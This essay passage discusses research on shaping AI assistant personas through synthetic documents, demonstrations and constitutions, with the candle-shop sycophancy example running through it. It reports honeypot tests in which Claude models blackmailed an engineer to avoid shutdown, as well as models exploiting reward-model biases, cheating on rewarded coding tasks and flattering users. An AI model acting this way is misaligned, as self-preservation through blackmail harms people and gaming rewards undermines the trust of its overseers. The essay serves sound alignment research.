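Tice and colleagues also inserted kind, reliable AIs into old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for example. Training on these stories improved the test scores much less than training on the synthetic documents did. Most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, and their events have little in common with the test questions. A model of this size may also be unable to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn's adventures to the design of its successor.

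### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic has tried similar methods on much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests called honeypots, in which a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In the best-known honeypot, the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*.

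Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in three honeypots. The model's average misalignment rate on the honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by instructing the model to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant discussed its ethical reasons in these replies, and training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

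The odds rule may explain this. An assistant might pass up a chance to blackmail someone because it didn't notice the chance or because it expected to get caught. If it explains why blackmail would be wrong, those possibilities become less likely. But a sycophant who knows that the grader likes ethical reasoning could write the same explanation.

Deleting the instruction probably matters too, by the logic of inoculation prompting in reverse. When no instruction accounts for the good behaviour, that behaviour should reveal more about the Assistant. It reportedly also helped to put an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals before an admirable reply in the training data. A good reply to that prompt is stronger evidence of good character than the same reply to a neutral one.

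The most efficient dataset tested consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It contained no honeypots, yet three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved honeypot transcripts. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

The conversations resemble the candle shop case more than the blackmail case does. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to extend automatic defences that might cut off customers. The assistant declines to name a figure and says that an attack on another company is a poor reason to change the rule. But it begins by complimenting the user for thinking carefully, so even this example gives slight evidence for the flatterer.

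The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting can change a reply's tone, caution and advice as well as its reasoning, and any of these changes might have lowered the rate.

### Documents before reinforcement learning

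Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to the pretraining prior. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seems to have reverted to what AIs usually do in stories about such situations. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had mostly affected the Claude character.

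To change that prior, the researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that follow them. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat data. The documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them were about blackmail. Many of the stories narrated how an AI set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism during a difficult conversation with a user. These skills seem useful to a benevolent persona, who has to be able to tolerate a user's displeasure.

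Anthropic's stories succeeded where the rewritten novels mostly failed, perhaps because the stories narrated the AI's reasons or because the model was more capable. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

They then tested whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and trained them all in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, on both the honeypots and the wider assessments. But this reinforcement learning rewarded the same sort of conduct that the documents described, so it was unlikely to erase their effect. A harder test would use coding tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they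 don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in such environments.

### How much the starting odds matter

If a small amount of text can lastingly change a model's behaviour, the odds of each persona that the model learns from human writing matter less than they seem to, because a developer can easily change them. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, less than 0.1% of the training text almost eliminated misaligned choices in the base model. A base model that leans towards flattery might be as easy to correct, although nobody has shown this with descriptions of frank assistants.

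If later training erases the change, the starting odds matter little for a different reason, since the later training largely determines the result. The experiment also partly supports this. Post-training closed more than half of the gap between the models that had read about good behaviour at the end and those that had read about bad behaviour, even though it was fairly light compared with what commercial assistants go through.

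The prior probably matters most in situations that later training doesn't cover. Claude 4's blackmail is consistent with this, because its chat training had included little about how to behave as an agent. Flattery is different because it occurs in ordinary conversation, which raters see most. A developer who added many stories about candid advisers and then rewarded business advice that users approved of would probably still get a model that flatters users when advising them on business. The stories might help more in a setting that no rater had scored, such as a long project in which the model has to tell its user that weeks of work were wasted.

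### Care and flattery in Claude's constitution

Descriptions can state a motive, which rewards and plain demonstrations can't. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, calls for "genuine care and ethical motivation" and the practical wisdom to apply them, and generally prefers judgement to strict rules. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, contrasted such care with flattery in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She said it can be right to show care for people by telling them something hard to hear, without being harsh.

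On this view, warning the candle-shop owner about her rent is part of being kind to her. A rule such as "always mention the weaknesses of a business plan" would produce the same warning, but a sycophant could follow that rule and still flatter her about everything else.

Part of the constitution's role in training became public by accident, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The published version is over 35,000 tokens long. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted on a link page by skybrian (2026) also called *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the text at several stages of training. Claude itself uses it to write relevant conversations, replies in line with its values, and documents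 that teach the constitution, and to rank possible replies.

The constitution therefore affects both the prior and the feedback, so we can't tell from a released Claude model how much the descriptions contributed on their own. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments separate the two better, but they measured blackmail and sabotage more directly than flattery.

### Two versions of a caring assistant

An open study comes closer to comparing the sycophant with the benevolent assistant. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small assistants to adopt each of 11 personas, using a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The sycophantic persona always agrees and gives lavish praise. Two others are benevolent. "Flourishing" tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, while "loving" is gentle and validates people's feelings.

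The training had two stages. In the first, which used demonstrations, a larger model answered prompts while following the constitution, the small model answered the same prompts without it, and DPO trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. In the second, which mostly used descriptions, the small model wrote about its own character in 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on that text.

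Maiya and colleagues measured the result by repeatedly offering a model two traits from a list of about 150 and telling it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. Both caring personas chose traits such as arrogance less often, but the flourishing persona shifted more strongly away from sycophancy and towards ethics. A developer who asks only for a loving assistant may therefore get one that is less willing to tell the candle-shop owner about her wages.

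The three original models had rather different preferences, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Training on the loving persona raised this to 0.87. This is further evidence that consistent training can overcome a model's starting tendencies, at least for traits that show in how the model expresses itself.

The second stage also made the characters more stable. In one test, the original assistant answered first, and the trained model continued when the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then predicted the persona from the continuation. Its score, where 1 is perfect, rose from between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage to between 0.86 and 0.95 after both. But a classifier can recognise a persona by its tone, and Maiya and colleagues say their training changes manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined,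 each in its own style.

Character training can reduce a model's accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 54.7% on TruthfulQA before training, 47.9% as the flourishing persona and 47.4% as the loving one. The loss was smaller in Llama, and Gemma's scores rose slightly. An instruction in the constitution to tell hard truths evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will get better at distinguishing true statements from popular errors. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also made more mistakes, which suggests that developers should check the accuracy of any model they train to be kind.

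The first stage carries another risk. Blank and colleagues found that DPO can pass on a habit that none of the training replies show. If the larger model tends to give in when users object, a small model might pick up that habit even while being trained to be candid. Objecting to the flourishing models' correct answers would show whether this happens.

### Describing a character and acting as one

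A model might learn to describe a benevolent assistant without behaving like one. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot does, but they were much worse at doing it themselves. A model's ability to recite the constitution therefore doesn't show that it can behave as the constitution describes.

Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude. Their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this to mean that the model has not fully adopted the Claude persona. They also found that reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open questions about values, which suggests that knowing the text is not enough to improve those answers.

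However, their models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open questions better and to blackmail less. This is evidence against pure recitation, because a blackmail test requires the model to act. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could have improved both recall and behavior without one causing the other. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' model is stronger evidence, because it exploited five reward-model biases that it had encountered only in descriptions.

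Tice and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because their test tells a model that it is an AI and asks it to pick one of two actions. A model could do well by knowing what a good AI is supposed to choose. The models were too small for tests that would have required them to carry out their choice.

Researchers could easily compare the two abilities for flattery by asking a model what a caring assistant would say about the candle-shop plan, then having an excited owner send it the same plan in a separate conversation. A sycophant who has read the constitution would mention the missing wages in the first answer but not in the second.
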